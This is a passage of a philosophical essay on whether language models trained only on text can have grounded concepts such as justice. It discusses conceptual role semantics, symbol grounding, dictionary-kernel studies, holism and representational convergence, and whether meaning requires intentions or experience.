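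Those who think so often rely on *conceptual role semantics*, the theory that a word's meaning is its role in thought and talk. The modern form of the theory goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Gilbert Harman developed a version based on how thoughts lead to one another in reasoning. Robert Brandom's version is based on what speakers commit themselves to. For example, someone who calls a gift charity is committed to saying that the giver didn't want a reward. On these theories, such inferences give the word *charity* its meaning, as well as showing that someone understands it.

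Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to language models. They point out that a postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be bigger than a house. Nobody has considered all possible stamps, so the concept can't come from a list of them. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could use a card to buy stamps, because *stamp* depends on *payment*.

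Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of these roles because people used their concepts to write it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. They don't claim that models have complete human concepts. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some words but not others. They also argue that we can determine meaning in a model only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or design alone.

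However, they set a rather low standard for having part of a role. They count it as important progress when a model assigns a high probability to the statement that stamps are attached to letters so that the letters can be delivered. A model could learn this largely from which words occur together, without drawing any of the inferences that Harman and Brandom had in mind.

Abstract words are the best case for the theory. We can point to a magistrate or a courthouse but not to justice, and people learn much of what they know about justice from language. But Banks and Connell (2022), in *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, found that abstract categories are also tied to bodily experience. Compared with concrete categories, they are tied more to hearing and *interoception*, the sense of what is happening inside one's body.

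### How many words need experience?

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on messages between two people until it can imitate them. As the blogger anotherpanacea retells it in *Denotation Without Answerability*, the octopus can't keep up when the conversation turns to building a coconut catapult and can't help when a bear attacks.

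Current chatbots can explain how to build a catapult and what to do about a bear, so this part of the argument is weaker now. The rest doesn't depend on how well the octopus talks. If someone put a coconut and a stone in front of it, it couldn't work out which was the coconut from anything it had heard. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, but reply that the octopus lacks only part of the concept. Similarly, people had a concept of water long before they knew it was H₂O.

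The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls the general difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. Because definitions eventually become circular, someone who knows no words of a language can't learn it from a dictionary. To calculate how many words a reader would need to learn in some other way, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, treated four dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines.

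They first removed every word that no definition uses. This left other words unused, so they removed those too, and repeated the process until only a *kernel* of about a tenth of the dictionary remained. The kernel is full of circles like the one between *fair* and *just*. A reader who already knows either word can break that circle. The smallest set of words that breaks every circle is enough, in principle, to define all the others.

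| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain about 1.5% of the words, though the figures for the two larger dictionaries are approximate because exact ones would take too long to compute. Each dictionary has a huge number of such sets, so there is no single list of basic words.

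These numbers probably make the task look easier than it is. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered collection of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A reader would also need enough grammar to tell a debtor from a creditor.

The study offers support to both sides on whether words can have meaning for a model that learns only from text. Such a model has learned none of its words from experience, so by Harnad's argument all of them are ungrounded. But little might be needed to ground them. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a few examples were enough to match a text-trained model's structure to the real one. Harnad requires much more. In what appears to be his own comment on Benzon's post *Steven Harnad*, he says the test is whether a robot could pass for a person who understands, for a lifetime if necessary.

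Another reply is that models can get their grounding from people. Most people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without seeing it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that models may likewise inherit reference from the people who wrote their training data. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models rely on content that people have already grounded, but conclude that this gets around the problem without solving it. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether second-hand grounding counts as grounding than about what models do.

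### What text leaves out

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a human concept a model can learn from text by comparing how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The table shows the number of properties for which the researchers found no evidence that a model and a person agreed less than two people do.

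| Kind of property | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor, such as pleasantness (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory, such as smell (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 passed this test on how pleasant, exciting and large people consider a thing, and on how much in control it makes them feel. So text alone can teach a model a good deal about how people feel about things. But GPT-3.5 failed on every sensory and motor property. GPT-4 did better, which may be partly due to its training on images, since it improved most on properties related to vision. However, it also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

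The results give less support than one might expect to the idea that abstract words can get their meaning from relations among words alone. The researchers found no clear overall difference in agreement between abstract and concrete words, so the kind of property mattered more than the kind of word. The sensory properties on which both text-only models failed included interoception, which is especially important for abstract categories.

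### The same words about something else

Even knowing exactly how words are related might not be enough to tell what they are about. For example, people on two islands could use the same three words, but write only about crime on one island and only about the weather on the other.

| Word | What comes next | Crime island | Weather island |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zim* | always *pol* | theft | cloud |
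| *pol* | *rax* three times in four, otherwise *zim* | trial | rain |
| *rax* | always *zim* | repayment | rainbow |

The islands produce indistinguishable texts. A model could learn all the probabilities of one word following another and still have no reason to think that *zim* means theft rather than cloud. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, makes this argument about whole languages. Two communities in very different worlds might share no concepts but have languages with the same number of words and the same probabilities. Nissani concludes that a model can't understand either language, since it learns only the words and the probabilities.

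The example works because three words have so few relations. Nissani argues that if one community's language has certain statistics, another's could too, however unlikely this is. But one language with those statistics doesn't show that a completely different set of concepts could produce them. By Nissani's own account, the statistics arise partly from what the words mean. If the weather islanders also wrote about umbrellas, which people open in the rain and leave on trains, the crime islanders would need something that behaves the same way at trials.

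*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) raises a similar problem about the word *and*. An AND-gate is an electronic component whose output is on only when both inputs are on. It has the same structure as the logical rule for *and*, but it could be part of an ordinary electrical panel that has nothing to do with truth. The same component could also compute *or* if "on" stands for false, because its output would then be false only when both inputs are false.

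Reversing *just* and *unjust* would be much harder. If we swapped the two words in everything ever written, the texts would describe people demanding compensation for just treatment and praising judges for unjust verdicts. To make sense of them, we would also need to reverse the meanings of *demand*, *praise* and many other words. The more relations a word has to other words, the fewer concepts could fit them all.

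Some evidence suggests that real languages have little of this ambiguity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a method that translates between languages by aligning word vectors learned separately from text in each, without any examples of which words correspond. But the speakers of these languages live in the same world and have similar concepts, so the method's success can't show what would happen with Nissani's two communities.

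A supporter of conceptual roles could also point out that the islanders do more than write. After *zim*, people on one island check their locks and people on the other bring in the washing. If a word's role includes what people perceive and do, *zim* has a different role on each island. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even theories based on inference require some interaction with the world. This answers the objection for people, but a model trained only on text would then have only part of the role. The rest might be easy to supply, since anyone who saw a rainbow labelled *rax* could work out what the other two words mean.

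### Does anyone share a concept?

*Holism* is the theory that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. If all of those relations contribute to its meaning, a change to any word could change the meaning of every other. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary and beliefs, so no two would mean the same thing by *justice*. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore are holism's best-known critics.

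Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, reply that communication doesn't require identical relations. They trained small models on growing collections of text and tracked how the word vectors moved. The vectors can all move together without changing anything important, but a change in the distances between them could cause misunderstanding. They found that words people use often and consistently are less prone to such changes. If *justice* is at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from *fairness*, *law* and *revenge* for one speaker, and 1.1, 2 and 2.8 for another, the two can probably still understand each other.

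Fodor and Lepore argued that earlier appeals to similarity assume what they need to explain. To compare two speakers' networks, we have to know which point in one corresponds to which point in the other, and this seems to require that the speakers already share some concepts. Matching the points by spelling would work for most words, but not when two speakers use *justice* for different things. The translation method answers the objection better because it finds the correspondence from the structure of the networks themselves.

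Comparing language models is a practical way to test whether separate learners end up with similar structures. Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024 that they do, and called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis is that larger and better models become more alike, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they all approximate the structure of the same world.

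The evidence depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Global measures compare the overall arrangement of items in two models, while local measures compare only which items are close together. Suppose the five words nearest to *justice* are *fairness*, *law*, *rights*, *equality* and *mercy* in one model, and *fairness*, *law*, *rights*, *court* and *revenge* in another. The models share three of the five words, so their local overlap is 0.6, whatever the exact distances are.

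Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that just making networks deeper or wider can raise these scores. They corrected for this by calculating what scores would arise by chance. Most of the global convergence then disappeared. Models trained on text and models trained on images still had similar sets of neighbouring items, but the distances between neighbours didn't match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the original evidence may therefore have been spurious correlation.

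The global result is still in dispute. The usual method compares many layers and keeps the best match, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for this selection can itself make the convergence disappear. The current evidence best supports a weaker reply to holism than the one Grindrod and colleagues give, namely that different learners may share a concept's neighbours without sharing the distances. It isn't clear how much communication that would allow.

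Arranging concepts in similar ways also doesn't guarantee that models reason well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. On one global measure of similarity, the models were more alike on problems they all tended to fail (0.897) than on those they tended to solve (0.830).

### Do words need intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a model writes is meaningless even if its words have the right relations. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would say that she was wrong, although her sentence would be true if *bat* had its other meaning. So what she said depends partly on what she intended. They think this applies to all words, because the same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, and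 speakers have to adopt the conventions of one.

The intentions needn't be conscious. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, as when Sita's concept of the animal causes her to say "bat". They deny that models have even implicit intentions. One reason they give is that a model encodes *bat* as the same vector whatever the word means.

That is true only of the vector the model looks up at the start. After attention adds information from the surrounding words, the activations for *bat* differ between a story about caves and a story about cricket. If editing those activations could change which meaning the model goes on to write about, the model would meet much of their own description of an implicit intention.

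Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on this detail. If English speakers had always written the same texts but meant something very different by them, a model would have learned the same settings. They conclude that the model is sensitive to patterns in the text and not to its meaning. But as with the two islands, it is unclear whether people who meant something so different would have written the same texts.

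They also reject the idea that models borrow meaning from their training data. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention would have to be very slight, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it.

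Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. We can read the trail as if someone had written it, and may even learn something true from it. They call this *ersatz meaning*. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an ant whose trail spelled out a sentence about a bat couldn't then answer questions about it. A model usually can, and its internal states help explain how. Those states might represent justice by Harding's criteria even if the model's sentences don't count as assertions.

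### A model that nobody has wronged

Even if a model trained on text defines justice well, judges new cases well and uses the same internal pattern for both, it has never been cheated and loses nothing when a magistrate rules wrongly.

The best reason to think that a model lacks part of the concept is that people may understand injustice partly through how it feels. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues define *Schadenfreude* as glee at another's misfortune. They think further definitions could explain *another* and *misfortune*, but that people have to learn *glee* from experience. Understanding *unjust* could similarly depend on experiencing resentment. A model might represent that Rodrigo's customers were angry, and what they did about it, without representing how their anger felt.

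Some evidence suggests that people and models approach abstract words differently. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states less often. Across the words, the best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so agreement between models doesn't show that they share our concepts.

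But when the researchers asked models to rate how strongly nouns relate to emotion, morality, colour and the like, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. Models seem to contain much more information about the experiences behind these words than their unprompted answers show. The 0.97 may also exaggerate the gap, because averaging over a group of people removes individual quirks, whereas ten answers from one model are more like ten answers from one person.

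Experience may matter most for wrongs that nobody has described yet. The phrase *sexual harassment* dates from the 1970s, but women knew before then that something was wrong with how their employers treated them. If a model had been trained on what people had written by 1960, few of its texts would have described this treatment as an injustice. The model might have inferred the injustice from other cases in which powerful people abuse their position, but it couldn't have started from its own experience of being mistreated.

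On the other side, we don't usually think someone must have suffered a wrong to understand that it is one. A magistrate who has never bought saffron can understand that Rodrigo wronged the girl, and we would remove one who had a stake in the case. Texts also contain the testimony of a vast number of people who were wronged, including what they demanded and what failed to satisfy them. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind represent colours much as sighted people do. If people can learn this much about colour from others, a model could presumably learn as much about injustice.

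The comparison with magistrates is imperfect, because even a magistrate who has never been cheated has surely been treated unfairly in some other way. Blind people also have other senses and feelings to draw on. A model trained only on text has no such experience, so it can learn about being wronged only from people's descriptions.

Having no stake in a judgment is different from lacking experience. On Brandom's theory, someone who calls Rodrigo's scales unjust makes a commitment that others can hold them to. A chatbot can withdraw the judgment when a user objects and lose nothing. Models can nevertheless act on moral distinctions, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked helping to defraud elderly people far below being trusted with something important. If the role of *unjust* includes guiding action, a model that refuses to help Rodrigo and keeps refusing under pressure has more of that role than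 one that only classifies his scales correctly. Conceptual role theorists could reasonably disagree about whether the model would also need to care about the girl, because some could count caring as part of the role and others as a separate reason to act on it.
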